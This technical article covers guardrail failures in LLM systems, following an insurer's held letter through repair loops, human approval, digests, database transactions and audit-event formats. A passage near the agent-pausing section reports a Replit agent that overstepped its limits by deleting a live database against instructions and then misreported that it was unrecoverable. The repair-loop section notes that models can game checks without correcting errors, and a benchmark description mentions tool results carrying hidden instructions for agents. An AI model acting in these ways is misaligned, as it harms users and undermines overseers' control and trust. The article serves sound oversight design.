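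The comparison changes when a check crashes, because a crash is not evidence that the letter is wrong. If 1% of drafts contain a wrong sum, releasing an unchecked one costs about £12 on average. Holding it for a person to review costs less than £6, but an outage affects every draft at once. At four minutes each, 20,000 drafts would take more than 1,300 hours to read. It makes more sense to hold the drafts until the database is back, rerun the check, and give people only those that fail or still have no verdict. If someone may have caused the crash on purpose, the 1% estimate no longer applies, and those drafts should go to a person first.

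Holding drafts has some drawbacks that are hard to put in a formula. Held letters contain names, claims and sometimes medical details, which the insurer must protect and eventually delete. A draft can go out of date while it waits, for instance if the customer's claim is settled. Reviewers who spend time on false positives have less time for the drafts that need review. And a hold with no deadline can amount to a discard. If nobody opens the queue for three weeks, the customer has had no answer, even though the insurer's records still show the letter as pending.

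The insurer therefore needs a rule for drafts that nobody reviews in time. If it released them automatically, customers would receive unchecked letters whenever the review queue was overloaded. OpenAI's advice to fail closed is better here, provided that someone also tells the customer and passes the complaint to a person who can answer it from scratch.

### When waiting does harm

In a live chat, a customer who asks whether an excess applies expects an answer within seconds. If staff don't approve the reply until the next morning, the customer will have left the chat. Holding the reply may still help the insurer find out what went wrong, but the insurer has to send the customer a different message straight away, such as one explaining that the chat can't confirm the amount but can connect them to a member of staff.

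Sometimes it works better to ask the customer a question. Amazon's reasoning check can find that a reply is right under some conditions and wrong under others, or that the customer's message has two possible meanings. In these cases, AWS suggests asking the customer to clarify and then checking a new answer. If a reply depends on whether an earlier payment included a policyholder's hire car, a chat assistant can ask the policyholder, who will probably know. Asking the customer won't correct a figure that the assistant invented.

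Emergencies need an answer that staff approved beforehand. Suppose a policyholder writes at night that water is coming through the ceiling above the fuse box. The model drafts sensible advice but includes a telephone number that isn't on the approved list, so the output check fails. Releasing an unverified number or sending no reply could each be dangerous. The system should immediately send a short safety text prewritten by the insurer's experts, with the correct emergency number, and alert the person on duty. The draft can wait in the queue for later review.

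In any setting, the user should learn that the answer is late, that a person is dealing with it, when to expect a reply and whom to contact if the matter is urgent. The customer in Draft 4711 might receive this: "We're checking our reply to your complaint. You'll hear from us by 5 p.m. tomorrow. If you need help before then, call this number." The notice shouldn't mention £1,240, since that would make the promise the insurer is trying to check. It also shouldn't explain the rule in enough detail to help an attacker get round the check.

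A longer wait is worse when people hear nothing. During an outage, Cloudflare now sends its customers updates at fixed intervals, for example every 30 or 60 minutes, even if nothing has changed, so they can plan their day. For a complaint, a daily message would be enough.

Users can sometimes fix the problem themselves. In an example from LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, a tool for arranging guardrails in sequence, a message contains personal details, and the sender gets a request to remove them and try again. This is much more helpful than a general refusal, and no reviewer is needed.

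### A repair loop with a limit

Holding is expensive enough that a system should try to repair the output first, as the insurer's did. The number of attempts needs a limit, because a model can fail the same check indefinitely. In pseudocode, with the insurer's limit of two repairs:

```
MAX_REPAIRS = 2
history = []
output = model(request)

for attempt in 0, 1, ..., MAX_REPAIRS:
    result = check(output)        # reruns the check if it crashes
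    add output and result to history

    if result is PASS:
        release output
        stop

    if result is NO_VERDICT:
        leave the loop            # a new text won't mend the check

    if attempt < MAX_REPAIRS:
        output = model(request, output, result.reason)

hold output with history
alert a person, with the full history
tell the user that the answer is delayed
```

When a check finds a violation, the model writes a new text and the software checks that. If the check crashes instead, the software repeats it on the same text, and if there is still no verdict, it stops asking the model for new versions. The system also saves the draft before alerting anyone, so that it doesn't announce a review of a draft it failed to save.

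The history saves the reviewer work. Draft 4711 alone shows one unexplained sum, but together with its two earlier versions it shows that the model kept producing £1,240, which may mean the figure has a real source. A third attempt might have removed the number or written it out in words that the check can't read. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to pass the check without correcting the letter, which is a reason to keep the limit low.

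AWS suggests a limit of two to five rewrites for its reasoning check, but is less definite about what to do if the reply still fails. In its diagram of the loop, the last step is to return the best response with a warning. In its table of recommended actions, AWS advises blocking a reply that still contradicts the rules and sending a fallback message. Its list of good practices permits either. If the insurer used a warning, it would send a promise of £1,240 with a note that the figure may be wrong, which would be hard to explain to the customer and perhaps harder to explain to a court.

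In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) published and tested a loop that ends with a person. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios in which an agent must use tools to complete a task in one of six areas, including customer service, finance and email. The tools work normally in 398 scenarios. In the other 182, a tool returns something difficult, such as an error, incomplete data or text with hidden instructions for the agent. The agent passes if both its final answer and sequence of tool calls are correct. The team ran six models from late 2025, and the best combination of model and software passed 74.8% of the time.

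Three guardrails then examined each tool call before the software carried it out. One checked for missing or invalid arguments, one for a required step that the agent had skipped, such as looking for conflicts before creating a calendar event, and one for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any guardrail found a problem, the agent received the reasons and could try again up to twice. After that, the software permanently blocked the call and sent a person an alert with the full history of the interaction.

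With Claude Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex, a common framework for building agents, the results were:

| Result without guardrails | Scenarios | Changed by the guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 151 | 30 became passes (19.9%) |
| Passed | 429 | 2 became failures (0.5%) |

The total number of passes rose from 429 to 457. The guardrails raised each of the six models' scores by between 2.8 and 7.7 percentage points. Putting safety instructions in the prompt did less for every model and slightly lowered one model's score. Specific feedback on an individual call apparently helps more than general advice given in advance.

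The 0.5% figure probably understates how often the guardrails were wrong, because it counts only tasks that passed before and failed afterwards. If a guardrail flagged a correct call and the agent found another acceptable way to finish, the task still counts as a pass, even though the extra attempt added cost. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped generate the scenarios, powered the guardrails and graded the results. Its grades agreed with human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but a weakness in the model could affect both the guardrails and the grading.

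The experiment also didn't test whether alerting a human helped. Naik and colleagues measured what the loop achieved by itself, and no one responded to the alerts. After the repairs, 121 of the original failures remained, but the totals don't show how many led to an alert and how many the guardrails missed. If all 121 had led to an alert, a person would have had to deal with about a fifth of the tasks.

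### Products that leave the decision to the operator

Flowable, a platform for automating business processes, comes closest to offering a hold as a standard setting. In Flowable's *Guardrails*, the operator chooses a response for each check. "Log warning" lets the output continue, and Flowable suggests it for testing and borderline content that staff want to observe. "Reject" discards the model's answer and sets a flag so the surrounding process can try a different prompt, send a standard message or involve a person. "Skip" does the same for input, before the model runs and incurs a cost.

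For violations that should never get through, Flowable recommends a "business error", which interrupts the process and can start another branch, such as a review task. The output can be held only if the designer has built that branch. Otherwise, the error undoes the whole transaction. Flowable also stops at the first violation, so a reviewer would learn that Draft 4711 contains an unknown sum but not that it also addresses the customer by the wrong name. For drafts that go to reviewers, it would be better to run the remaining checks too.

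LiteLLM's flow builder offers four actions after each step: go to the next guardrail, allow the request, block it, or return a custom message. None of them holds an output for human review. The first action lets an operator send anything a quick filter flags to a stricter one, which reduces false positives without running the stricter filter on all traffic.

The same action can also run one guardrail twice, which LiteLLM recommends for timeouts and rate limits. In its example, though, a request that fails the first run and passes the second is allowed, even if the first run caught a real violation. If a guardrail misses 10% of violations at random, rerunning it whenever it catches one raises the share that get through to 19%. Repeating the insurer's comparison of figures does no harm because the result is always the same, but a language model used as a judge may well give a different result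 the second time.

Amazon's reasoning check detects problems but never blocks a reply, so the application has to act on its findings. The check returns one of seven kinds of finding, from "valid" to "too complex", which is more precise than a simple pass or fail. AWS recommends a different action for most of them. It suggests rewriting a reply that contradicts a rule, asking a question when a reply is ambiguous, and either splitting up a reply that is too complex or replacing it with a notice that the system couldn't verify it. AWS permits sending a reply without this check if it falls outside the subject of the rules.

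The check can also fail to run without any error. With two of Amazon's interfaces, developers must mark the text they want checked. If they forget, the request succeeds without the reasoning check. The only sign is that a usage counter, `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits`, is zero. An application that decides what to do with each finding should therefore treat a zero as a missing verdict.

Databricks offers a simpler choice between enforcing a guardrail's action and only logging its result. This is useful for a trial, but the operator can't make a single check strict about payments and relaxed about greetings.

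### Choosing a disposition for each kind of failure

The right response depends on how bad a wrong output would be, whether anyone could undo it, how long the recipient can wait, and whether the check found a violation or failed to finish. An organisation can settle most cases in advance with a table like this one:

| If the output is wrong | Time available | Violation remains after repair | Check gives no verdict |
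|---|---|---|---|
| Slight harm, easy to undo: a clumsy sentence in an internal summary | Any | Release and log | Release and log, then check later |
| Serious or permanent harm: a letter that promises money | Hours or days | Hold for a person | Rerun the check when it is available; hold for a person if it still can't finish |
| Serious or permanent harm: a promise of money in live chat | Seconds | Withhold the text, send a fixed reply and offer a member of staff | Try a second check once, then do the same |
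| Serious harm from a wrong answer and from silence: advice during a flood | Seconds | Send approved safety text and alert the person on duty | The same |
| Serious or permanent harm from an action: a payment or a deletion | Any | Don't carry it out; ask for approval | The same, and refuse if nobody answers in time |
| Nobody would ever release it: abuse, or text written for an attacker | Any | Discard the output and keep a record | Use whichever row above fits |

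Only one row lists discarding alone, because discarding suits only outputs that no reviewer would approve. Any other failure could be a false positive, so someone has to be able to release the output.

Draft 4711 belongs in the second row. If the figure is wrong, the insurer may have to pay £1,240 it doesn't owe or withdraw a written promise, which would probably upset a customer who has already complained. The insurer can't recall the letter after the customer has read it, but a reply to a complaint can usually wait a day. The check worked properly and found a violation that two repairs failed to remove, so the system should hold the draft for a person to review and tell the customer about the delay.

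If the database had been offline instead, the system would hold the same letter until the check could run, and the letter might never need a reviewer. In live chat, the customer would get a fixed reply and an offer to talk to a member of staff. If the only fault were a stiff greeting, the insurer should send the letter and log the fault. Holding it would waste a reviewer's time and delay the letter by a day.

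## How is held work stored, approved and released?

Draft 4711 will probably wait overnight for a reviewer. Before morning, the customer may phone with new information, a colleague may edit the claim file, or the server may restart. The insurer therefore needs to store the draft as a record with a defined state, and its software must block any change of state that the rules don't allow.

### States and transitions

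| From | To | Who makes the change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Checking | Software | The model has finished writing |
| Checking | Generated | Software | A check finds a violation and a repair attempt remains |
| Checking | Released | Software | Every check passes and no person has edited the text |
| Checking | Held | Software | A failure is unresolved, or a person has edited the text |
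| Held | Checking | Software | A crashed check can run again |
| Held | Approved | Reviewer with authority over the sum | The reviewer accepts this exact text |
| Held | Edited | Reviewer | The reviewer changes the text |
| Edited | Checking | Software | The reviewer saves the new version |
| Held | Rejected | Reviewer | The reviewer decides that nobody should send it |
| Held | Expired | Software | The deadline passes |
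| Approved | Held | Software | The text, or a fact the reviewer relied on, has changed |
| Approved | Released | Software | The approval still matches the draft |

Rejected, expired and released are final, so a late click on "Approve" can't revive an expired draft.

Suppose the model writes Draft 4711 at 10:14 on Monday. The draft fails the check, and still fails after going back to the model twice. At 10:15 the software saves it as held and tells the customer to expect a reply by 5 p.m. on Tuesday. A reviewer opens it at 9:30 on Tuesday morning and finds a £900 repair bill and a £340 car hire bill in the file, which add up to the £1,240 in the draft. But the insurer has already paid for the car hire, so the reviewer changes the sum to £900. The new version passes the check and is saved as held until the reviewer approves it. The mailing program then sends the letter and marks it as released.

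If the insurer still owed the £340, the failure would be a false positive, and the reviewer could approve the original text unchanged. The approval would override only that failure in that draft.

The model must never be able to approve its own work. Padosoft's *Human-in-the-loop approvals* describes a safeguard for tool calls in Laravel, a web application framework. The model receives a reference to the waiting call, but approving the call requires a separate secret token that the model never sees. The server also determines who made the decision and ignores any name the browser supplies.

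### What to store with the draft

The reviewer on Tuesday needs to know what the software knew on Monday. For Draft 4711, the insurer should store:

- the exact text, its recipient and any attachments
- the customer's complaint, the instructions to the model, and the parts of the claim file it received, as they stood at the time
- both repair attempts, with the message that the software sent to the model before each
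- the name of the failing check, its reason, and whether it found a violation or crashed
- the version of the policy that the check applied, and of the model that wrote the letter
- the deadline for a decision

The policy version matters if the rules change while the draft waits. The insurer might decide on Monday evening to accept totals that can be calculated from figures in the file. A reviewer who saw only the new rule wouldn't understand why the software had stopped the letter.

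Software that pauses agents also saves their work, but often only temporarily. Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, stores only what it needs to resume a run and deletes it once the run finishes. nr-llm, the TYPO3 extension described earlier, also clears its saved state when a run ends. The insurer can't rely on this saved state to explain the decision a year later, so the audit event should hold the lasting record.

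### Saving the draft and the event together

If the insurer saves the draft and then writes the audit event, a crash between the two steps leaves a held draft with no event. If it writes the event first, a crash could leave an event for a draft that was never saved.

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the held output and its audit event are in the same database, one transaction can save both. Every later change of state also needs to be saved in the same transaction as its event, so that the database can't contain an approval without a record of who gave it.

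Many organisations keep their events in a separate logging service, which the database's transaction doesn't cover. They can use an outbox, an extra table in the same database as the drafts:

```
begin transaction
    save Draft 4711 with state = HELD
    add event 88102 to the outbox
commit

# a separate program, running continuously
for each unsent event in the outbox:
    deliver it to the logging service
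    mark it as sent
```

If the second program crashes after delivering event 88102 but before marking it as sent, it will deliver the event again on restart. The logging service can recognise the duplicate by its number. The alert to the reviewer can also go through the outbox, so that it is sent only after the draft is saved. TanStack, which publishes open-source tools for web developers, follows a similar order in its *Approval Flow Processing Architecture*. If the application has server storage, TanStack's software stores the complete approval request before it shows the pause to the user.

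Netresearch, the developer of nr-llm, originally recorded agent runs under the rule that a storage error must never break a successful run, so the code logged such errors and carried on. Netresearch's *ADR-132* (2026) reports that the rule also covered approvals. An administrator could approve a destructive action, and the software would carry it out even if it had failed to store who approved it. Since August, nr-llm has had to store the approval before it can execute an approved action that changes anything.

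### Tying the approval to the exact content

The reviewer approves a particular letter, but the database may hold a different one by the time the mailing program runs. A hash function can detect this. It turns content of any length into a short code called a digest, and changing one digit of the letter produces a completely different digest. SHA-256 is a common choice:

$$d = \text{SHA-256}(\text{text, recipient, attachments, sums relied on, failing check, policy version})$$

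The software must always write these fields in the same order and format, or the same letter could produce two different digests. It stores *d* with the approval. Before sending, the mailing program recalculates the digest from what it is about to send. If the result differs from *d*, the draft returns to held status.

Including too much in the digest causes unnecessary refusals. If the digest covered the whole claim file, a note that the customer had phoned would cancel the approval. Netresearch's digest covers only the proposed tool calls, because the conversation and its counters change every round and would make every approval out of date.

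The digest also has to come from the reviewer's screen. In nr-llm, a run can pause for approval, continue, and pause again with a different action. Netresearch's *ADR-109* (2026) recognised that someone with an old browser tab could approve an action they had never seen, so the page now returned the digest of the action on display. The software compared it with the stored action just before resuming the run. A small gap remained:

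1. Two administrators have the same proposed action on screen, and both click "Approve".
2. The software compares both digests with the stored action, and both match.
3. The first approval resumes the run. The model's action goes ahead, and the run pauses again with a new action.
4. The second approval, which has already passed its comparison, resumes the run and releases the new action, which neither administrator has seen.

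Netresearch closed the gap 18 days later by reversing the order. The software now claims the run first, which prevents any other process from resuming it, then reloads the action and compares the digests. It treats a missing digest as a mismatch. The same code calculates the digest for both the page and the comparison, since two versions could gradually diverge.

An unchanged action can still have a different effect if the data around it has changed. When a run pauses, nr-llm produces a preview of each change for the approver. At first Netresearch didn't require the underlying record to stay the same, which was reasonable for a tool that replaces a page title, because the old title doesn't affect the result. In August it released a tool that adds a file to those already in a page element. The preview might show two files becoming three, but if a colleague adds one in the meantime, the page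 ends up with four. Netresearch's *ADR-184* (2026) therefore ties the approval to the state shown in the preview. The insurer has the same problem with an instruction to "increase the offer by £340", which is safe to approve only if the digest includes the current offer.

What else the reviewer saw on the screen can also matter. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, from the documentation of a system that runs agents, describes a digest over everything the approver is told: the action, the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the possible damage, and how to undo it. If a reviewer had approved £1,240 for Draft 4711, such a record would show whether the screen had mentioned the earlier payment for the car.

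### Checking the text again

An edit creates a new version, and approval of the old version doesn't apply to it. The reviewer might type £9,000 instead of £900, or add a promise about next year's premium, so the software should run every check on the edited text, including those the original passed. It should also keep the model's versions unchanged. Otherwise the insurer would lose its evidence of what the model wrote and couldn't tell whether the reviewer had corrected an error or introduced one.

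A second check is useful even when nobody has edited anything. The *Approval workflows overview* for AI.Sentinel, a security library for AI applications, describes middleware that waits for a person's decision and then evaluates the guardrail again before the tool runs. The insurer could do this just before sending a letter. A failure the reviewer has knowingly accepted shouldn't stop the letter again, but a new failure should. For example, if someone settled the claim an hour after the approval, the draft would be held again.

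### Sending the letter once

Two copies of the mailing program may find the same approved draft at the same moment. Each can try to claim it with a conditional update:

```
UPDATE drafts
SET    state = 'SENDING'
WHERE  id = 4711
AND    state = 'APPROVED'
AND    digest = :approved_digest
```

`SENDING` is a short-lived marker between approved and released. If two attempts are made to change the same row, the database lets only one succeed. The other gets a result showing that it changed nothing, and stops. Netresearch's nr-llm uses the same technique when a run ends. If a second, late result arrives, nr-llm keeps the first result and logs the attempt, whereas the earlier code would have overwritten the first result.

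A crash while the letter is being sent is harder to handle, because if the draft is still marked `SENDING` when the program restarts, the letter may or may not have left. nr-llm had this problem with its background jobs. A worker program claims each job for 15 minutes at a time and must keep renewing the claim. If a tool took longer than that, the system treated the worker as stopped and ran the job again, so one approval could lead to two changes. Netresearch's *ADR-112* (2026) now requires the software to record a change before starting it and forbids a retry while that record remains in place.

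This prevents duplicates but can leave work unfinished. Netresearch's *ADR-141* acknowledges that a change that succeeded just before the crash looks the same as one the crash interrupted, and the software retries neither. In the insurer's case, someone would have to ask the mailing service whether Draft 4711 went out. It would be better to use a mailing service that accepts a unique number with each letter and ignores any letter whose number it has already received, because the program could then retry safely.

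An old worker can also start running again after another has taken over. GitLab gives its coding-agent service a new ID each time a job resumes, so that GitLab can ignore anything a leftover copy of the service sends under an old ID.

### Deadlines and silence

An unanswered request for approval should count as a refusal, for the reasons given earlier, but the software also has to act on it while staff still have time to do the work themselves. The insurer has promised a reply by 5 p.m. on Tuesday, so if Draft 4711 expires at 3 p.m. that day, a member of staff has two hours to answer the complaint from scratch. The software should record an expiry separately from a reviewer's refusal, because the two call for different remedies.

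AWS recommends timeouts for agent sessions that wait for a person, a separate queue for whatever has timed out, and an alert if timeouts keep happening. nr-llm relies more on its operator. According to Netresearch's *Agent runs*, the user guide to its approvals inbox, a run waits until someone decides on it or a clean-up job deletes it. The clean-up deliberately allows more time for waiting runs than for finished ones. An administrator can also cancel a run. This is adequate for a change to a web page, but a complaint could easily wait past its deadline.

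Reviewers may also not respond because they can't see the request. nr-llm's inbox shows an error if it can't load its list, so an empty inbox means nothing is waiting.

Approvals should also expire. If the mailing service broke down for a week after the reviewer approved Draft 4711, the offer might no longer be right. In AI.Sentinel's example, permission to delete a database lasts 15 minutes. For a payment, the insurer would want a narrower approval, such as the signed approvals in a Go software package on pkg.go.dev. Each one expires, includes a single-use number, and covers one action on one run.

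### Pausing an agent before it acts

A proposed action needs most of the same machinery, except that the software must stop the agent in the middle of its work. OpenAI's Agents SDK, the agent toolkit described earlier, does this for any tool that the developer marks with `needs_approval=True`. Suppose the insurer's agent can issue payments and proposes one of £1,240:

1. The toolkit doesn't run the payment tool. It ends the current call and returns a list called `interruptions`, along with the state of the run.
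2. The application converts the state into a form that a database can store, and saves it.
3. A reviewer looks at the tool's name and arguments. The application loads the state and marks the payment as approved or rejected.
4. The application passes the state back to the toolkit, which continues the same run.

The application should continue the same run. If it started again from the customer's message, the model might propose a different sum, which the reviewer's approval wouldn't cover.

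OpenAI's sample code prints the name of each tool waiting for approval, then approves it without asking anyone. This keeps the example short, but an application that copied it would record approvals that no person had given. The developer has to replace the automatic approval with a person's decision, and choose who may make it and how long to wait.

Approval requests can come from earlier agents in a chain as well as the last one, whereas OpenAI's output checks apply only to the last. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that if one agent hands its work to another, or uses another agent as a tool, any approval request still appears on the outer run, so the insurer's application has to look for requests in only one place.

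The reviewer needs to see the exact action, because a general instruction to be careful may not restrain an agent. A computer-science lecture at UT Austin discusses an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that erased a live database in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it ran a destructive command and deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. The lecture lists several missing safeguards, including a person's approval of the exact command, tied to that command by a digest.

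### Pauses and permissions in nr-llm

nr-llm gained a similar pause in July 2026. Netresearch's *ADR-084* (2026) describes how the software examines all the tool calls in a model's response before running any of them. If one needs approval, it saves the conversation and the waiting calls, and stops. After an approval it runs the calls and gives the model their results. After a denial it tells the model about the refusal, and the model continues from there. The user guide says that a denial ends the run, but *ADR-084* and a later record from August both describe the run continuing.

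A reviewer must approve or deny all the calls in a response together. If the insurer's agent proposed updating the address, issuing a payment and closing the complaint in one response, a reviewer who objected only to the payment would have to deny all three.

The pause had no practical effect at first, because a tool needed approval only if its developer had marked it, and Netresearch's *ADR-134* found that no tool outside the tests was marked. Developers already had to declare whether a tool changes anything, because other parts of the software used that information. Netresearch made this declaration trigger the pause, so developers can no longer forget to require approval. Tools on outside servers also need approval unless an administrator turns off that requirement for the whole server, and nr-llm ignores any label from the server that marks its tools as read-only. By 2 December, Netresearch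 offered 23 tools that make changes. All are off by default, and every call to them waits for a person's approval.

A resumed run acts with the permissions of whoever started it, so an editor who can approve runs but isn't an administrator could release an action that only administrators may perform. Programmers call this a confused deputy problem, where someone without the authority to do something gets a program with that authority to do it for them. Under Netresearch's *ADR-133* (2026), the approver must have permission to carry out the action as well as to approve it. In the insurer's case, a clerk who may settle claims of up to £500 shouldn't be able to approve a letter that offers £900.

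Together with the digest and the stored approval, this makes three conditions, which nr-llm tests in order after it has claimed the run:

| Condition | Applies to an approval | Applies to a denial |
|---|---|---|
| The digest matches the action now waiting | Yes | Yes |
| The approver may carry out every change in it | Yes | No |
| The software has stored the approval | If the action changes anything | No |

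If a condition fails, the run goes back to waiting and someone can decide again. If the software can't put it back, it ends the run, because a run marked active with no program working on it would never appear in the inbox. Denials skip the last two conditions because they execute nothing, and blocking a denial would leave a dangerous action open for someone else to approve. However, nr-llm may lose the name of the person who denied the action. The insurer can avoid this by saving each denial and its event in one transaction.

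None of this stops people from approving their own requests. Netresearch's *ADR-172* (2026) added an optional rule that the person who started a run may deny it but not approve it, with no exception for administrators. The rule is off by default because many websites have only one operator. If an organisation turns it on without a second authorised person, its runs will get stuck. The insurer could apply the same idea to edited letters by asking a colleague to approve any draft in which the reviewer has changed a sum.

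### Flagged text in nr-llm

These improvements all apply to tool calls. In July, nr-llm still lost any text for which a guardrail required approval. Netresearch wrote at the time that, to fix this, the guardrail would have to return the flagged content and the conversation, as the tool pause already did, and left that change for a separate decision.

It isn't clear whether Netresearch has since built this. According to the current user guide, a run also pauses when a guardrail requires approval, which would be new. But the approval card in the same guide shows only tool calls and their arguments, so a reviewer would have no letter to read. None of the titles in Netresearch's *Architecture Decision Records*, which run to ADR-186, is about releasing flagged text.

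Gaugewright's *Review & release outputs* describes a system that withholds a run's output from the other party by default if the run could have read someone's private material. The output stays withheld until that person releases it. Once Gaugewright has finished the screen for reviewers, the other party will be able to ask for the text but will see only a placeholder.

The insurer could use nr-llm to hold letters for approval by making "send this letter" a tool. Each letter would then be an argument of a tool call, which nr-llm can already store, display, link to an approval and release. But nr-llm pauses every call to any of its own tools that make changes, so all 20,000 letters a day would need approval. To hold only the letters that fail a check, the insurer would have to store the drafts in its own application.

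## What must an audit event record, and how can the record be trusted?

The customer may dispute the £900 offer long after the insurer has deleted Draft 4711. The audit event then has to show what the guardrail found, why the letter waited a day and who changed the sum. The insurer's engineers already collect many records about their software, but they designed most of them for finding faults, where a few missing records rarely matter.

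### Debug logs, traces and audit events

A debug log is a list of messages that help programmers find faults, such as "claim-file lookup took 4 seconds". A trace is the timed record of one request through the system, and each step in it is a span. The trace for Draft 4711 would have a span for each of the three versions the model wrote and for each version's check. The draft's audit events have to account for each decision that the software or a person made about it.

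| | Debug log | Trace | Audit event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find a fault in the code | Show where a request was slow or failed | Show what someone or something decided, and on what grounds |
| Completeness | Whatever the programmer chose to print | Often only a sample of requests | Every event of the kinds the organisation records |
| Lifetime | Usually days or weeks | Usually days or weeks | Often years |
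| Effect of losing one | A fault may take longer to find | Averages hardly change | Nobody can account for that decision |

ApeiroRA, a reference design for cloud platforms, makes a similar distinction. Organisations usually have to keep audit logs for a long time, and software providers must guarantee that the logs are complete. ApeiroRA recommends storage that prevents anyone from changing a record once it is written. It collects its data with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for traces, logs and measurements. OpenTelemetry has no standard fields for audit logs and no guarantee that they will arrive, but ApeiroRA's developers are working with the OpenTelemetry community to add both.

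Traces can also omit the failures that matter most to an auditor. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the default engine in NeMo Guardrails logs each request internally and builds the spans from that log after the request has finished. If the server crashed just after a check failed, the failure would probably have no span.

### Why audit events must bypass sampling

Storing every trace is expensive, so many organisations keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that a sample of 1% or less can often represent the rest very accurately in busy systems. Such a sample can show how long the insurer's checks take on average, but it is little use to someone asking about a particular letter.

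The most common method, head sampling, chooses traces by their ID at the start of a request, before any check has run. It therefore can't favour the requests that later fail. If the insurer keeps a share *s* of its traces and *n* drafts fail, the expected number of failures without a trace is

$$(1 - s)\,n$$

With *s* = 10% and 100 failures, the insurer loses about 90 of them. A fault that affects only three letters has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of leaving no trace.

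Tail sampling waits until a trace is nearly or fully complete before deciding whether to keep it, so it can keep every trace that contains an error. This helps engineers, but it isn't safe enough for audit events. Software often doesn't treat a failing verdict as an error, so someone has to write a rule that looks for it. OpenTelemetry warns that a tail sampler may have to fall back on a simpler method when it can't keep up with the traffic. The reviewer's decision on Draft 4711 also comes almost a day after the sampling decision. Where regulation prohibits dropping data, OpenTelemetry advises against sampling unless the unsampled data can go to cheaper storage.

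Writing the events as logs avoids the sampler, but two settings in OpenTelemetry's specification can still cause events to be dropped. The first, `trace_based`, makes the logger drop any record that belongs to an unsampled trace. It is off by default, but an engineer might turn it on to save money. The second, `minimum_severity`, drops records below a chosen level, which could include a guardrail result that a developer labelled as routine information.

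A full queue can lose events too. AI.Sentinel's OpenTelemetry forwarder sends audit records through OpenTelemetry's software, which by default queues up to 2,048 of them in memory. If the receiving service is down for long enough, the queue fills and OpenTelemetry drops new records. AI.Sentinel's own counter for dropped audit records would still show zero, because the loss happens outside AI.Sentinel's code. The insurer avoids this by saving each event in the same database transaction as the draft, and can still send a copy to its tracing system for the engineers.

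### A common format for guardrail results

Guardrail products name their results differently, so a search across several products needs separate rules for each. A draft proposal to OpenTelemetry in December 2025 would have standardized the results by recording each check as a span called `apply_guardrail` and each security finding as an event. The proposed fields cover the guardrail and its target, the decision and the reason for it, the policy version, the category and severity of the risk, and a hash of the content. One objection from reviewers was that some checks need a verdict between pass and fail.

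OpenTelemetry has been slow to settle such fields. In June 2026 it moved its generative AI conventions, which define the names and meanings of fields, to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026), by Kovrr, which sells AI-governance software, reported in the same month that the conventions contained no standard verdict on whether an output complied with a policy. Kovrr considers the omission deliberate, because a standard verdict would require a standard policy, and policies differ between organisations.

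That isn't a strong reason to leave the field out. The conventions already include an event for the score, label and explanation an evaluator gives an answer, as Wang describes. Two organisations can use it without agreeing on how to judge answers, and the same should be possible for guardrails.

*OTEP*, a proposal by the GitHub user eeee2345 in May 2026, sets out five fields for recording threats to AI agents. They identify the rule that matched, its rule set, the severity, the action taken and an optional link to related records. The action can be `allow`, `block`, `warn` or `ask`, and `ask` covers approval by a person. eeee2345 left open whether `warn` and `ask` should remain separate. The insurer would need both, because `warn` lets a letter go out while `ask` holds it until a person answers. A reviewer asked eeee2345 to remove product names so that the standard wouldn't appear to favour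 one set of rules. A project member then redirected the discussion to the generative AI repository, and eeee2345 closed the proposal the day it opened.

Microsoft's OpenTelemetry library already includes a working version. It records each check as a span under the operation the check protects, so three checks on one draft would produce three spans under the span for writing it. Each span contains the guardrail's name, its target, its decision and, optionally, a reason. The span can also include the text itself, but developers are supposed to record it only where they have explicitly allowed content capture.

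A check can report several findings. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* lists eight fields for each finding but requires only the risk category and severity. The policy's version is optional, although the insurer would want it recorded every time so that a reviewer can judge each verdict by the rule that applied when it was made. A field for other details can hold entries such as `pattern:ssn`, which means the text matched the pattern of a US social security number. This field must never contain the number itself.

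Microsoft's sample code starts the span with the decision `ALLOW` and changes it to `DENY` after the check has run. If the check crashed between those two lines, the span would presumably still show `ALLOW`, a weakness that developers could easily copy. A safer starting value would be "not evaluated".

Microsoft also attaches each finding to its span as a "span event", a method that OpenTelemetry is phasing out. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* tells developers to write new events as logs linked to the current span. Existing data will remain valid. The change suits audit records because, by default, a log can survive even if the sampler drops its trace.

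None of these formats covers human review. A span can show that a guardrail denied Draft 4711, but it has no field for whether the system then held, discarded or released the letter. It also has no fields for who reviewed the letter, what they decided or how long they took.

### The event for Draft 4711

The insurer can use the proposed fields and add its own fields for the review. It writes this event at 10:15 on Monday, after the second repair fails. The hashes are shortened here.

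```json
{
  "schema_version": 1,
  "event_id": 88102,
  "event_type": "unresolved_failure",
  "time": "2026-11-30T10:15:04Z",

  "run_id": "run-20931-a",
  "trace_id": "9c1e5b7a2f8d4e60b3a7c4d15e92f086",
  "complaint_id": "C-20931",
  "draft_id": 4711,
  "draft_version": 3,
  "model": "letter-writer-8",

  "guardrail": "sum_in_claim_file",
  "target": "model_output",
  "policy_version": "2026-11-12",
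  "check_status": "completed",
  "verdict": "fail",
  "reason": "1,240 GBP is not in the claim file",
  "risk_category": "unsupported_payment",
  "severity": "high",
  "repairs": [
    {"from_version": 1, "to_version": 2, "verdict": "fail"},
    {"from_version": 2, "to_version": 3, "verdict": "fail"}
  ],

  "content_hash": "sha256:c07a41...",
  "content_location": "drafts/4711/3",
  "disposition": "held",
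  "decide_by": "2026-12-01T15:00:00Z",

  "previous_hash": "sha256:71d05e...",
  "hash": "sha256:e2b89c..."
}
```

`check_status` and `verdict` are separate so that a crash can't be mistaken for a pass. If the claim-file database had been offline, the status would be "error" and the verdict would be empty. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a system for controlling agents' tool calls that follows a similar rule. If the store that counts recent calls is unavailable and the operator has not chosen strict enforcement, the system can still decide, but it marks the affected rules "not evaluated" instead of passed.

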